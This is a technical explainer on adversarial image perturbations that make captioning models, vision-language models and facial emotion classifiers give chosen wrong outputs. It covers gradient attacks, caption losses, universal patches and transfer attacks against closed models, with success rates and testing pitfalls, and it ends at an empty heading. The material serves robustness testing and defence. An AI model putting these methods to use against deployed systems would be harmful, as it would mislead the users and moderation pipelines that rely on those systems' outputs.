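# Small image perturbations that mislead image captioning and facial emotion recognition

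## How captioning and emotion models read an image, and why small changes can mislead them

An adversarial perturbation is a set of small changes to an image's pixels that a person doesn't notice but that lead a machine-learning model to a wrong answer. Researchers demonstrated this kind of weakness in 2004 in the linear classifiers used by spam filters, and in 2013 two groups independently found an effective way to compute such changes for neural networks, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the attack taxonomy of the US standards agency NIST. Most early attacks on image models targeted classifiers, which pick one label from a fixed list. The same kind of change can also mislead captioning models, which describe a picture in words, and facial emotion classifiers, which name the expression on a face.

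Captioning and emotion models both use a trained network to turn pixels into numbers, then produce their output from those numbers alone. Testing such a system, or judging someone else's attack on it, requires knowing how it gets from pixels to output and what the attacker could change.

### From pixels to a caption

Vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text, now do much of the captioning. Qwen3-VL, an open model family, is a typical example. Its technical report (Qwen, 2025) describes three modules. The image encoder divides the image into small patches and turns each into a list of numbers called an embedding. The merger, a small connecting network, compresses each 2 × 2 block of embeddings into one visual token, which has as many numbers as the language model uses for a word. The language model then writes the caption from the visual tokens and the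 user's instruction.

In Qwen2.5-VL, according to *A failure of Imagination* (2026), the patch vectors enter the language model's context like the embedding of any other token. *Counting Circuits* (2026) describes the encoder of another open model, LLaVA-1.5, in much the same way, as a "visual tokenizer". The language model therefore gets information about the image only through the encoder. If the encoder's output for a photograph of a cat resembles its usual output for a dog, the language model has little except the wording of the question to help it correct the error. The newer Qwen3-VL also uses a mechanism called DeepStack, which takes features from three levels of the encoder and adds them to the first three layers of the language model. This carries finer detail forward, and presumably gives a perturbation more than one way to affect the language model.

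The caption then grows one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, picks one, appends it to the text and runs again. The log-probability of a whole caption is therefore a sum over steps:

$$\log P(y \mid x, q) = \sum_{t} \log P(y_t \mid x, q, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the image, $q$ the instruction, $y_t$ the token at step $t$ and $y_{<t}$ all the tokens before it. The formula is useful to an attacker because it scores any caption, including a false one, and the score is differentiable with respect to the pixels. Generating the caption one token at a time also helps the attacker, because once the model has written "a dog" about a cat, every later token is conditioned on that mistake.

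Developers seldom train an encoder from scratch. LLaVA-1.5 uses the encoder from CLIP, a widely used model trained to match images with text, and Qwen3-VL's encoder starts from the published SigLIP-2 weights and is trained further. Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, argue that pretrained encoders keep their weaknesses when they are reused, so a perturbation made for an ordinary image classifier can fool the encoder and pass its error on to the language part. An attacker who cannot inspect a product may still be able to download a closely related encoder. An unaltered text prompt also offers little protection, since Vassilev and colleagues report that altering one kind of input can compromise a multimodal model even when the other inputs are intact.

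### From a face to one of seven labels

Facial emotion recognition usually involves more image preprocessing than captioning. Software finds the face, locates landmarks such as the corners of the eyes and mouth, rotates and crops the face to a standard position, and resizes it. *Facial Expression Recognition in the Deep Learning Era* (Georgiou, Psiris and colleagues, 2026) gives 112 × 112 and 224 × 224 pixels as typical sizes. The network then computes a score for each emotion class, and a softmax function converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The class with the highest probability becomes the label.

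The usual emotion classes are anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness, surprise and neutral, though some systems add an eighth. Among the free toolkits compared in *OpenAHBU* (Wu, Huo and colleagues, 2026), Py-Feat, LibreFace and Behaviour4All use seven classes and OpenFace 3.0 uses eight. This difference alone makes their error rates awkward to compare.

When testing an attack, it matters whether the attacker perturbs the original photograph or the finished crop. A perturbation to the photograph goes through detection, alignment and resizing before it reaches the classifier. Perturbing the crop is easier, but it assumes access to the inside of the system. If a paper reports only a success rate and a perturbation budget, readers can't tell which image was perturbed.

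The seven emotion labels are imprecise. Georgiou and colleagues note that fear and surprise share much of their facial configuration and that human annotators disagree about ambiguous faces. A switch from fear to surprise is therefore weaker evidence of a successful attack than a switch from happiness to anger, and some images will have a wrong label before they are perturbed. The label also describes only the displayed expression, and inferring what the person feels usually requires more information than the face provides. Some newer systems use a vision-language model for the whole task. The model answers a question about the face in ordinary language, so everything about captioning models also applies to emotion recognition in these systems.

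### The perturbation and its budget

An ordinary digital image stores each pixel as three whole numbers from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue. The perturbation, written $\delta$, is the list of amounts that the attacker adds to those numbers. The perturbation budget, $\varepsilon$ (epsilon), is the most that any one of them may change:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

The symbol on the left is the max norm, the largest absolute value in the list. Papers usually write the budget as a fraction of the scale. A budget of 8/255 lets every value move by up to 8 levels, about 3% of the range. A red value of 120, for example, may end anywhere from 112 to 128. The limit applies to each value separately, so the attacker may change every value by the full amount at once.

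Other limits cap the number of values that change, leaving the size of each change free, or cap the overall length of the perturbation as a vector. All these limits are imperfect proxies for whether a person would notice the change, since eight levels of speckle are easier to spot on a clear sky than on gravel. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), whose formulation in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* most later work follows, choose the allowed changes to capture perceptual similarity, but they acknowledge that richer notions of similarity still need research.

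An epsilon is easy to misread without knowing the pixel scale and the kind of image. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed the answer of the classifier GoogLeNet with an epsilon of 0.007. On a scale from 0 to 1 that would be nearly two levels, but GoogLeNet converts pixels to a different scale, on which 0.007 corresponds to one level. For handwritten digits they used 0.25, a quarter of the full range, arguing that the digits are practically black and white and that people can still read them easily.

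### Why small changes add up

Suppose a model computed a score as a plain weighted sum of its input values, $w^\top x$, where $x$ holds the pixel values and $w$ one weight for each. Adding a perturbation changes the score by $w^\top \delta$. The attacker gets the largest increase by moving every value up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative, each by the full budget. With $n$ values and an average absolute weight $m$, the increase is

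$$\varepsilon \, m \, n$$

Goodfellow and colleagues argue that small changes can add up to a large shift in the score because $n$, the number of values in an image, is large. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. If each moves by 8/255 in the harmful direction and the average absolute weight is 0.001, the score shifts by 150,528 × 8/255 × 0.001, or about 4.7.

Suppose the score is the gap between "surprise" and "happiness" in an emotion classifier, and happiness leads by 3 points on the clean photograph. Softmax turns that lead into odds of about 20 to 1. After a shift of 4.7, surprise leads by 1.7, at odds of more than 5 to 1, even though no single pixel has changed much.

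Random noise of the same strength has almost no effect because its contributions cancel. If each value moved up or down by 8 levels at random, and every weight had a magnitude of 0.001, the typical shift would be about 0.012, nearly 400 times smaller than the shift from the attack. A tester can therefore learn very little about a system's resistance to an attack from its tolerance of grainy photographs.

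The argument that small changes add up is exact for a truly linear model. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and their perturbation, with a generous limit of 0.25, raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. They hypothesised that deep networks also behave almost linearly, because designers build them that way to make training easier. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this assumption and contradicted it. A clean image and its adversarial version did not lie in the same linear region of the network, and the path between them crossed more boundaries between regions than a path in a random direction. Adding up small changes is still a good intuition for why the number of pixels matters, but it does not fully explain how deep networks are misled. Researchers have proposed other explanations, including that models rely on patterns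 in the data that predict the label well but mean nothing to a human eye.

### Two ways to compute a perturbation

A deep network has no single weight per pixel, but it has a local substitute. The gradient of the model's loss, a number that measures how wrong the output is, gives for each pixel value the direction in which a tiny change would increase the error. Software computes it with the same procedure that trains networks. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes a single step in that direction:

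$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \, \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

In this formula, $x$ is the clean image, $y$ its correct label, $\theta$ the model's weights, $L$ the loss, and $\nabla_x L$ the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. The sign function reduces each component of the gradient to +1 or −1 (or 0 where the component is zero), so nearly every pixel value changes by the full budget. To target a chosen wrong answer, the attacker replaces $y$ with that answer and subtracts the step instead of adding it.

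One large step relies on a gradient that holds only near the clean image, and if the loss surface bends, the direction goes stale along the way. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha \, \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big)$$

Here $x^t$ is the image after $t$ steps, $\alpha$ is the step size, and $S$ is the set of allowed perturbations. The projection $\Pi$ moves any pixel value outside the budget back to the budget's edge. Implementations also keep every value between 0 and 255.

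*FDeID-Toolbox* (2026), a software kit for disguising faces from recognition systems, has typical default settings: a budget of 8/255, steps of 2/255, 20 iterations and a random starting point within the budget. Four steps in one direction use up the budget, so the method has many iterations left in which to change direction. The kit's loss pushes the embedding of the altered face away from that of the original, so it doesn't need a final answer from the model. An attacker can do the same to the encoder of a captioning model without running the language part.

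PGD has become the standard attack for testing models largely because of experiments by Mądry and colleagues, who restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The loss levelled off after a few steps, and the final values were close together. They conjectured that no method using only gradients would do much better, though they allowed that isolated, stronger perturbations might exist. Their experiments used small classifiers of digits and tiny photographs, and the loss surface for a full sentence from a captioning model is far more complicated. Before reporting that an attack failed, testers should at least check that the loss had stopped improving by the end of the run.

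### Altered inputs and altered training data

FGSM and PGD, as described, are test-time attacks, which security researchers also call evasion. They cause a trained model to make errors on altered images without changing its weights. Poisoning happens earlier, when an attacker adds or modifies training examples so that the resulting model misbehaves, possibly even on unaltered images. In clean-label poisoning, the image still matches its label or caption to a human reader, so a person checking the dataset finds nothing wrong. A backdoor combines both kinds of attack. The attacker uses poisoned training data to make the model respond to a trigger, then puts that trigger into an input at test time. Vassilev and colleagues therefore single out backdoors as needing control of both training and test data.

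People often use these terms more loosely, calling any doctored image "poisoned" even if no model ever trains on it. Specialists also differ. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (Akhtar, Mian and colleagues, 2021) treats "poisoning" as more or less a synonym for backdoor attacks, which leaves out poisons that need no trigger. In most cases, an attack can be identified as a test-time attack if replacing the altered image with a clean one immediately restores a correct answer and the model's weights never changed. The distinction matters because cleaning incoming images does not fix a model that learned from bad data. The same file can also serve in both kinds of attack. A perturbed photograph on a public web page may mislead a captioning model that processes it today and end up in another model's training set next year.

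### What a test has to fix in advance

Success rates for untargeted and targeted attacks are not directly comparable. An untargeted attack on a seven-class emotion classifier succeeds if it produces any of the six wrong labels, while a targeted attack must produce a specific one. The difference is greater for captioning, where an untargeted attack needs only to cause some error in the sentence, while a targeted attack must produce a particular false statement. Evaluators must also decide how large an error counts as success in the untargeted case.

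Then there is what the attacker knows. In a white-box test the attacker can read the model's weights and so compute gradients directly. In a black-box test the weights are out of reach, which still leaves several quite different situations:

- A system that returns its confidence scores lets the attacker estimate the gradient from many slightly different queries.
- A system that returns only its final label gives away less per query. For classifiers, Vassilev and colleagues put the cost of recent black-box methods at typically under 1,000 queries.
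- With no queries at all, the attacker computes the perturbation on a surrogate, a model whose weights are available, and hopes that it transfers to the real target.

Many papers use "grey-box" for access between these extremes, such as knowing the architecture but not the weights. Akhtar and colleagues avoid the term and class such cases as white-box attacks with restricted knowledge, so readers can't tell from the label alone what a paper assumes the attacker knows. For example, the weights of a captioning product built on a public encoder may be secret, but an attacker who guesses the encoder is much better placed than "black-box" implies.

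Jain and colleagues tabulated 65 studies of attacks and vulnerabilities in multimodal language models, of which 36 assumed black-box access, 16 white-box, 4 grey-box and 9 a mixture. The count includes attempts to bypass safety rules as well as attempts to cause false descriptions, so it only roughly indicates how common each type of access is in captioning research.

Few real attackers have white-box access. Testers assume it because it approximates the worst case, and defences that survive only weaker attacks have tended not to last. Real attackers may not use gradients at all. Vassilev and colleagues describe a commercial phishing-page detector that flagged 4,600 samples as uncertain. Researchers found 100 adversarial examples among them, made by cropping, masking and blurring.

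## Testing a captioning model whose weights are open

A tester who can download a captioning model can try to make it write a chosen false sentence about any photograph. The method is projected gradient descent (PGD) with a target sentence instead of a target label. White-box attacks on captioning differ mainly in how they score the sentence and how they update the image at each step.

### The loss for a chosen caption

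The usual score is the negative log-probability of the target caption, summed over its tokens:

$$L(\delta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(y_t \mid x+\delta, q, y_{<t})$$

Here $x+\delta$ is the perturbed photograph and $T$ is the number of tokens in the target caption $y$. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, use this formula both for targeted attacks, which lower the loss of a false caption, and for untargeted attacks, which raise the loss of the true caption.

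Suppose the target caption is "a dog on a beach", the photograph shows a kitchen, and each word is one token. If the model gives every target word a probability of 0.01, each word adds −ln 0.01, or about 4.6, to the loss, for a total of about 23. If the perturbation raises every probability to 0.9, each word adds about 0.1 and the total falls to about 0.5. The probability of the whole caption rises from one in ten billion to 59%. In practice, the words start with different probabilities. After "a dog on", the word "a" is likely whatever the photograph shows, so most of the loss comes from "dog" and "beach".

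Many systems use greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token. A target token with a probability above one half must be the most probable, so in this example greedy decoding would write the target exactly. A system that samples each token according to its probability would write it in only 59% of runs. A total loss below ln 2, or about 0.69, guarantees that greedy decoding will write the target, because every target token then has a probability above one half.

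The formula supplies the target caption's earlier words as context at every position, even if the model would not yet have written them. Researchers call this teacher forcing. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Attention Hijacking* that computing gradients through the model's own word-by-word writing is prohibitively slow because the steps can't run in parallel. With teacher forcing, one pass through the model scores the whole caption. But the loss is calculated from earlier words that the model may never write in use, so the tester still has to let the model write freely and read the result.

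### Show-and-Fool

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017) introduced Show-and-Fool in *Attacking Visual Language Grounding with Adversarial Examples*. They believed it was the first attack on neural captioning models. They tested it on Show-and-Tell, a 2015 model in which a convolutional network processes the image and a recurrent network writes the caption. Vision-language models have since replaced that design, but much of the later work uses the same kind of objective.

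Show-and-Fool has no fixed budget. It minimises a weighted sum of the caption loss and the squared length of the perturbation:

$$\min_{\delta} \; c \cdot \text{loss}(x+\delta) + \|\delta\|_2^2$$

The weight $c$ sets the importance of the caption relative to the visibility of the change. The software raises $c$ until the attack works, then searches for a smaller value that still works. The results therefore include an average distortion instead of an epsilon.

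For the caption term, Chen and colleagues mostly used a variant of the token loss. At each position, it compares the model's raw score for the target word with the highest score of any other word, and it stops counting the position once the target leads by a set margin. The optimiser then works on the target words that don't yet have that lead, instead of raising a probability from 0.95 towards 0.99. The plain log-probability loss gave similar results.

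They also tried a looser goal, in which the caption only had to contain certain keywords, in any order. For each keyword, the loss uses the position where that word is closest to being the model's top choice. With no target sentence to supply as context, the method feeds in the model's own current caption and updates it every five steps. Keywords could then compete for the same position, a problem they called keyword collision. If "dog" and "cat" are both strong candidates for the second word, the loss is low for both, but only one can go there. To prevent this, they excluded from each keyword's loss any position where another keyword was already the top choice.

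On 1,000 photographs from COCO, a public collection of everyday scenes, the attack produced the exact target caption for 95.8%. When the target was one, two or three keywords instead of a full caption, it succeeded on 97.1%, 97.5% and 96.0% respectively. One caption changed from describing a cake on a table to "A dog and a cat are playing with a frisbee". Each exact-caption attack took about 38 seconds on a single graphics card.

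The average length of the perturbation was 2.2 for exact captions and between 1.6 and 2.6 for keywords, with pixel values running from −1 to 1. At 299 × 299 pixels, the standard input size of the image network, a length of 2.2 corresponds to a typical change of about half a level per value on the 0 to 255 scale, though some values may have changed much more.

The 95.8% success rate depends on the choice of targets. Chen and colleagues took each target from the model's own caption for another photograph, to be sure the model could write it. A more unusual sentence might have been harder to produce. On the other hand, they counted a caption as a success only if it matched the target exactly, and the captions that failed still shared many words with their targets.

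They also showed that fooling the image network is not enough to control the caption. Two standard classifier attacks on that network alone changed its label to the chosen one every time, but the captions mentioned the chosen object, or a broader category such as "food" for broccoli, in only 22.4% of cases for one attack and 34.5% for the other. Most of the encoder's errors in this experiment did not produce the caption the attacker intended, although Jain and colleagues are right that such errors can pass into the text.

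### Attacks on current vision-language models

*Attention! Your Vision Language Model Could Be Maliciously Manipulated* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) presents the Vision-language model Manipulation Attack (VMA), which aims to control every token of the output. VMA uses the same probability of a target sequence but a new optimiser, because ordinary PGD had failed to produce exact target sentences when the team tried it on LLaVA.

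VMA makes two changes. It replaces the sign step with Adam, an optimiser that keeps running averages of the gradient and its square, so that one misleading gradient does less harm. It also removes the projection back into the budget. The attacker optimises a free variable $z$ for each pixel value and computes the image from it:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x_{\text{low}} + \sigma(z)\,(x_{\text{high}} - x_{\text{low}})$$

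The function $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and $x_{\text{low}}$ and $x_{\text{high}}$ are the lowest and highest values the budget allows. Every $z$ therefore gives an image within the budget, and the loss changes smoothly with $z$.

Wang, Wang and colleagues tested five prompts, each with ten images and ten target outputs, on four open models: LLaVA, Qwen2-VL, Phi-3 and DeepSeek-VL. Success rates ranged from 78% to 100% across models and prompts, averaging about 90%. The figures for Phi-3 and DeepSeek-VL are identical for four of the five prompts, which may be a copying error. The targets included text unrelated to any photograph, such as the name of the conference. In an example from the paper's 2025 preprint, all four models described a photograph of pasta on a stove as "Friends gathered around a pizza ready to enjoy a meal together."

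The attack was even more reliable when it only had to make a model deny that an obvious object was present. The researchers asked each model whether an object was present in 518 photographs that contained it. The models wrongly said no for 0.3% to 6.7% of clean images and for at least 98.97% of images perturbed at a budget of 4/255. The paper acknowledges that longer target texts are harder to force and that the perturbations transfer poorly to models with other architectures, so these rates are weak evidence of how closed models would respond.

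On Phi-3, the attack's success depended on the optimiser. The attack succeeded in 71% of cases without the new variable or Adam's running averages, 79% with only the new variable, 88% with only the running averages, and 96% with both. The learning rate mattered even more, with success rising from 10% at 0.001 to 90% at 0.1. A tester who tried only the lower rate could have concluded that the model was robust when the attack was weak.

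Running an attack for more steps can raise its success rate when the perturbation limit is small. Malik and colleagues attacked LLaVA-1.5-7B with its ordinary CLIP encoder, using 10,000 steps of a PGD variant that adjusts its own step size. Targeted success approached 100% at both 4/255 and 8/255. They made 75 attempts, using 25 COCO photographs with three target captions each. That is enough to show that the model is highly vulnerable, but too few to distinguish a success rate of, say, 97% from 100%. Versions of the model with earlier robust encoders such as FARE resisted the attack only partly at 4/255 and mostly failed at 8/255, while the study's own robust models suppressed it.

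Their untargeted attacks used 500 photographs per dataset. They scored captions with CIDEr, which measures how closely a caption's wording agrees with captions written by people. On COCO, LLaVA's score fell from 121 on clean images to 13 at 4/255 and 6 at 8/255. Those attacks ran for 100 steps against a single reference caption. A stronger procedure, which tried several reference captions and attacked the surviving images again at higher numerical precision, lowered the score at 8/255 to 1.6. The difference between the two attacks was larger for questions about images, where average accuracy at 8/255 was 12.5% under the simple attack and zero under the stronger one.

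An attacker can also target the visual tokens instead of the sentence. *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception* (2026) describes a white-box method that pulls each visual token of the source image towards the token at the same position in a target image, and reports that a budget of 4/255 is enough to replace the meaning. Matching every token changes all the information about the image that reaches the language model. This probably explains much of the improvement over the classifier attacks in the Show-and-Fool experiments, which changed only a label, although the models differ too.

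### A small area is not a small change in brightness

All these attacks require a separate computation for each photograph. In *CaptionFool*, Parekh (2026) looked for a single change that works on any photograph. Parekh tested BLIP, a 2022 captioning model whose encoder divides a 384 × 384 pixel image into 16 × 16 pixel squares. The attack first finds the squares that the encoder weights most heavily across a small batch of photographs. It then optimises one noise pattern in those squares, using the token loss for a target caption such as "a picture of a balloon". The pattern and its position stay the same for every image.

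Parekh computed the patterns from 20 photographs in one collection and tested them on 50 from COCO. Changing 7 of 577 patches, about 1.2% of the image, gave an average success rate of 94% for harmless target words, 96% for offensive words and 95% for offensive slang. With five patches the averages were 84%, 89% and 78%, in the same order, and with three they were 52%, 61% and 46%. The total of 577 presumably includes a token that summarises the image, since a 24 × 24 grid has 576 squares.

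The paper describes these results as arbitrary target captions, but its examples suggest a looser standard. For the target word "bottle", one successful output was "a person on a motorcycle with a bottle". This is closer to Show-and-Fool's keyword goal than to its exact-caption goal. Parekh also says that the harmless words do not occur in COCO's training captions. That is hard to believe for "cake" and "bottle", because both are COCO object categories.

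Unlike the other perturbations, CaptionFool's is small because it covers little of the image. A budget of 8/255 allows all 442,368 values in a 384 × 384 colour image to change, each by up to about 3% of the range. CaptionFool's seven patches contain only 5,376 values, but those can change far more. Patch-Fool, the earlier classifier attack that Parekh adapted, deliberately sets no limit on how much each pixel can change, and its results look like patches of noise. CaptionFool clips its changes but reports no per-pixel budget, so a person may well notice seven noisy squares.

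Parekh also tried scattering the changes across the image for a more natural look, which required changing far more pixels. For the word "balloon", the success rate was 76% with about 20% of the pixels changed and 98% with 27%. For one offensive word, it was 6% with 20% of the pixels changed and 84% with 35%.

The patch result still matters where software captions images that nobody looks at, as in bulk indexing or content moderation, but it can't be compared with a success rate at 4/255. A tester should report the patch's area and its maximum pixel change separately, and not call a patch imperceptible without showing it to people.

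### How a white-box test goes wrong

The loss can fall even when the attack is failing. In the five-word example, suppose the optimiser raises the last four words to 0.99 but leaves the first at 0.01. The total loss drops from 23 to 4.6, and the average per token is 0.9. In a 20-token caption with one token at 0.01 and the rest at 0.99, the average would be only 0.24. But when the model writes freely, it probably starts with another word, and the high probabilities of the later tokens no longer apply because they were calculated with the target's first word already in place. The tester can catch this by recording each token's loss separately and generating a free caption every few dozen steps.

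*Corrupted but Correct* (Arokiaraj, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case, an attempt to make Qwen2.5-VL write "A coconut." about 200 COCO photographs. The attack had a perturbation budget of 16/255 and ran in two stages of 500 steps, first on the encoder alone and then on the full model. "Coconut" appeared in the free caption for only 38 photographs. For nine others, the first-stage loss was low but the caption didn't mention a coconut. For the remaining 153, the first-stage loss never fell below 0.5. According to the paper, the teacher-forced loss could approach zero while the model still described the photograph correctly.

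Their explanation is that the second token's rank never changed. They report that after "A", "coconut" ranked exactly 3,488th among 152,064 possible tokens for every photograph, clean or perturbed. This does not fit the near-zero loss. A token with 3,487 others ahead has a probability of at most 1/3,488 and adds at least 8.2 to the total loss, so the average over three tokens could not fall below 2.7. An identical rank across 200 photographs looks more like a measurement error than a property of the model. If a tester sees both a near-zero total loss and a correct greedy caption, the two runs most likely used different images, instructions or settings.

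Arokiaraj and colleagues also tracked the target word, "coconut", through the layers of the model. The perturbation moved the encoder's output towards "coconut" whether or not the attack succeeded. When the attack failed, the representations moved away again in the later layers of the language model. The researchers conclude that the language model, more than the encoder, determines whether an attack succeeds, though they note that the evidence is correlational and comes from one model and one target.

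The attack may also have been too weak. It used PGD with momentum and succeeded in 38 of 200 cases (19%). When Wang, Liu and colleagues ran a momentum attack on Qwen2.5-VL, it succeeded in 22% of cases, while VMA reached 86% and their own method 88%. The targets and settings differed, but a low success rate for a momentum attack does not show that a model is robust, because a better optimiser may still mislead it most of the time.

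The choice of photographs can also distort a result. In the coconut experiment, the attack succeeded on between 50% and 67% of photographs of trucks and trains, but on none of birds or beds. A measure of object texture that predicts vulnerability in older image classifiers had almost no correlation with the outcome (r = −0.05). Testers therefore can't screen out easy images by their appearance, and should use photographs from many categories.

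Sometimes the perturbation removes the true description without producing the intended one, leaving a fluent but wrong caption. *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception* also describes a mixed outcome called fusion, in which the caption combines content from the original and the target in one coherent story. In the VMA preprint's examples, after answering that the image showed no train, LLaVA described a nonexistent truck on a dirt road, and Phi-3 described a nonexistent car with a DJ booth on top. It is better to count exact matches to the target caption, captions that name the target object, and other errors separately, because counting every wrong caption as a targeted success overstates the attacker's control, and counting only exact matches misses real damage.

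A perturbation can also fail when the user rewords the request, because the optimiser computed it for one instruction. *An Image Is Worth 1000 Lies* (2024) examined whether one altered image could mislead a model under many prompts, and found only limited transfer with simple methods. Wang, Liu and colleagues measured the drop in success on three open models. The table shows how often each attack produced its target response when the question was the one used to compute the perturbation, a similar one, or one unrelated to the image.

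| Model | Attack | Same question | Similar question | Unrelated question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | PGD | 69.2% | 52.0% | 23.8% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | VMA | 98.8% | 51.2% | 8.6% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Attention Hijacking | 98.0% | 86.0% | 67.4% |
| InternVL-2.5 | PGD | 92.8% | 34.1% | 3.5% |
| InternVL-2.5 | VMA | 94.4% | 3.5% | 0.1% |
| InternVL-2.5 | Attention Hijacking | 97.8% | 97.1% | 95.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | PGD | 26.8% | 12.2% | 1.6% |
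| Qwen2.5-VL | VMA | 85.6% | 15.0% | 0.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Attention Hijacking | 88.0% | 79.0% | 66.2% |

This independent test also found that VMA has a high success rate with the original question, but on InternVL-2.5 that success nearly disappears with a similar question. The VMA paper claims strong transfer between prompts on the same topic but supports the claim with a handful of examples. PGD's 69% on LLaVA-1.5 is also hard to reconcile with that paper's report that PGD failed on LLaVA, though different targets and settings may explain the discrepancy.

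*Attention Hijacking* looks for the reason some perturbations fail when the question changes in the model's attention weights, which set how much each earlier token influences the next one. In certain middle layers, image tokens dominated the response when a perturbation survived a new question, but lost that dominance when it failed. The attack therefore adds a penalty to the caption loss wherever the average attention to image tokens falls below a chosen multiple of the attention to text tokens. It also shrinks the step size during the run, because with fixed steps the attack kept switching between success and failure near the end. A tester using fixed steps should save the best image found during the run instead of the last one, then try it with several ordinary caption requests.

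## Testing a captioning model that can only be queried

Commercial captioning models usually run behind an interface that accepts an image and a prompt and returns only text. A tester can't compute gradients through these models, whether they are general chat models or dedicated captioners such as those on Azure and Vertex. Most published attacks on them therefore rely on transfer from open surrogate encoders.

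### Moving one embedding towards another

A targeted transfer attack has four steps:

1. Choose one or more surrogate encoders with public weights, usually versions of CLIP.
2. Choose a target, which can be an image of what the closed model should describe or a sentence describing it.
3. Run PGD or a similar optimiser on the photograph, so that its embedding moves towards the target's while every pixel value stays within the budget.
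4. Submit the finished image to the closed model with an ordinary prompt, such as "Describe this image", and compare the answer with the target.

The third step needs a measure of how close two embeddings are. Most attacks use cosine similarity, which depends on the directions of the two lists of numbers and ignores their lengths:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \cos\big(f(x+\delta),\, f(x_{\text{tar}})\big), \qquad \cos(a,b)=\frac{a^\top b}{\|a\|_2\,\|b\|_2}$$

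Here $f$ is the surrogate encoder, $x$ is the photograph and $x_{\text{tar}}$ is the target image. The similarity is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but three are enough to show the calculation. Suppose the encoder turns a photograph of a kitchen into (2, −2, 1) and the target, a dog on a beach, into (1, 2, 2). Both have length 3, and their dot product is 2 − 4 + 2 = 0, so the similarity is 0. The gradient of the similarity with respect to the kitchen's embedding is (1, 2, 2)/9. A small increase in the second or third number raises the similarity twice as much as the same increase in the first. The software then propagates this gradient back through the encoder to the pixels.

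Suppose the surrogate maps the perturbed kitchen photograph to (2, 1, 2). Its similarity to the beach target is now (2 + 2 + 4)/9, or 0.89, and its similarity to the clean kitchen photograph has fallen from 1 to 0.44.

Nothing so far has involved the closed model. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) splits transfer into two requirements. The perturbation has to change the output of the closed model's encoder, and that change has to pass through the language part of the model and alter the answer. High similarity on the surrogate does not guarantee that either requirement is met.

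### Why the target is usually an image

The image-to-image method comes from *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models* (Zhao, Pang and colleagues, 2023), which compared two ways of using a target sentence. One moved the photograph's embedding towards the sentence's embedding. The other generated an image from the sentence with Stable Diffusion, then moved the photograph's embedding towards that image's embedding.

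Image matching transferred better than sentence matching to all six open models in the test, even though sentence matching scored much higher on the surrogate. With one CLIP encoder, sentence matching raised the similarity between the photograph and the target sentence from 0.14 to 0.57, compared with 0.30 for image matching. Zhao, Pang and colleagues suggest that sentence matching overfitted to the surrogate. Their figures support this, because the generated image itself scored only 0.31 against the sentence, so a perturbation that reached 0.57 was probably exploiting quirks of that encoder. The surrogate score alone is therefore a poor basis for choosing between perturbations.

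The benefit of image matching also varied greatly between models. The researchers used CLIP text encoders to score how similar each model's answer was to the target sentence. At a perturbation budget of 8/255, image matching raised the score from 0.45 to 0.76 on the captioning model BLIP, but only from 0.39 to 0.40 on LLaVA.

Querying the model helped where transfer alone had failed. Starting from the transferred image, Zhao, Pang and colleagues submitted about 100 slightly different versions at each step, embedded the model's answers, and used the differences in similarity to estimate a gradient. After eight steps, LLaVA's score rose to 0.54. The method needs only the model's text output but takes roughly 800 queries per image. In *SGHA-Attack*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) consider query-based attacks often impractical for large models because of delays and API costs, and later work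 on commercial models has focused on improving transfer.

### Crops and several surrogates

M-Attack, the predecessor of M-Attack-V2, adds random crops. At each step it crops one region from the photograph and another from the target image, and increases the similarity between their embeddings. This spreads details of the target across the photograph and makes the perturbation less dependent on exact framing, which matters because a commercial service may crop or resize the image before encoding it.

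M-Attack also uses several surrogates and averages their similarities, because a change that works on several encoders is less likely to rely on a peculiarity of one and more likely to work on another. Which encoders work best can depend on the model being attacked. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, compared pairs of surrogates that divide images into patches of different sizes. On Claude 3.7, a pair of CLIP encoders with 32-pixel patches succeeded in 70% of cases, while pairs with 16-pixel and 14-pixel patches succeeded in 16% and 6%. On GPT-4o, the 32-pixel pair did worst, with 79% against 96% and 94% for the other two. A tester who tried only one pair could therefore misjudge how vulnerable either model is.

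An attack can also match parts of the two images as well as the whole. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026) groups each image's patch embeddings into ten clusters and matches the photograph's clusters to similar ones in the target. The attack more readily leaves clusters unmatched when they have no good counterpart, because forcing a match could favour a coincidental resemblance on one surrogate. It also optimises over copies of the photograph at a quarter to four times the original brightness, with altered colour balance, so that the perturbation depends less on exact pixel values. Jia and colleagues tested it on models including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and report that it consistently outperforms earlier transfer attacks.

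### M-Attack-V2

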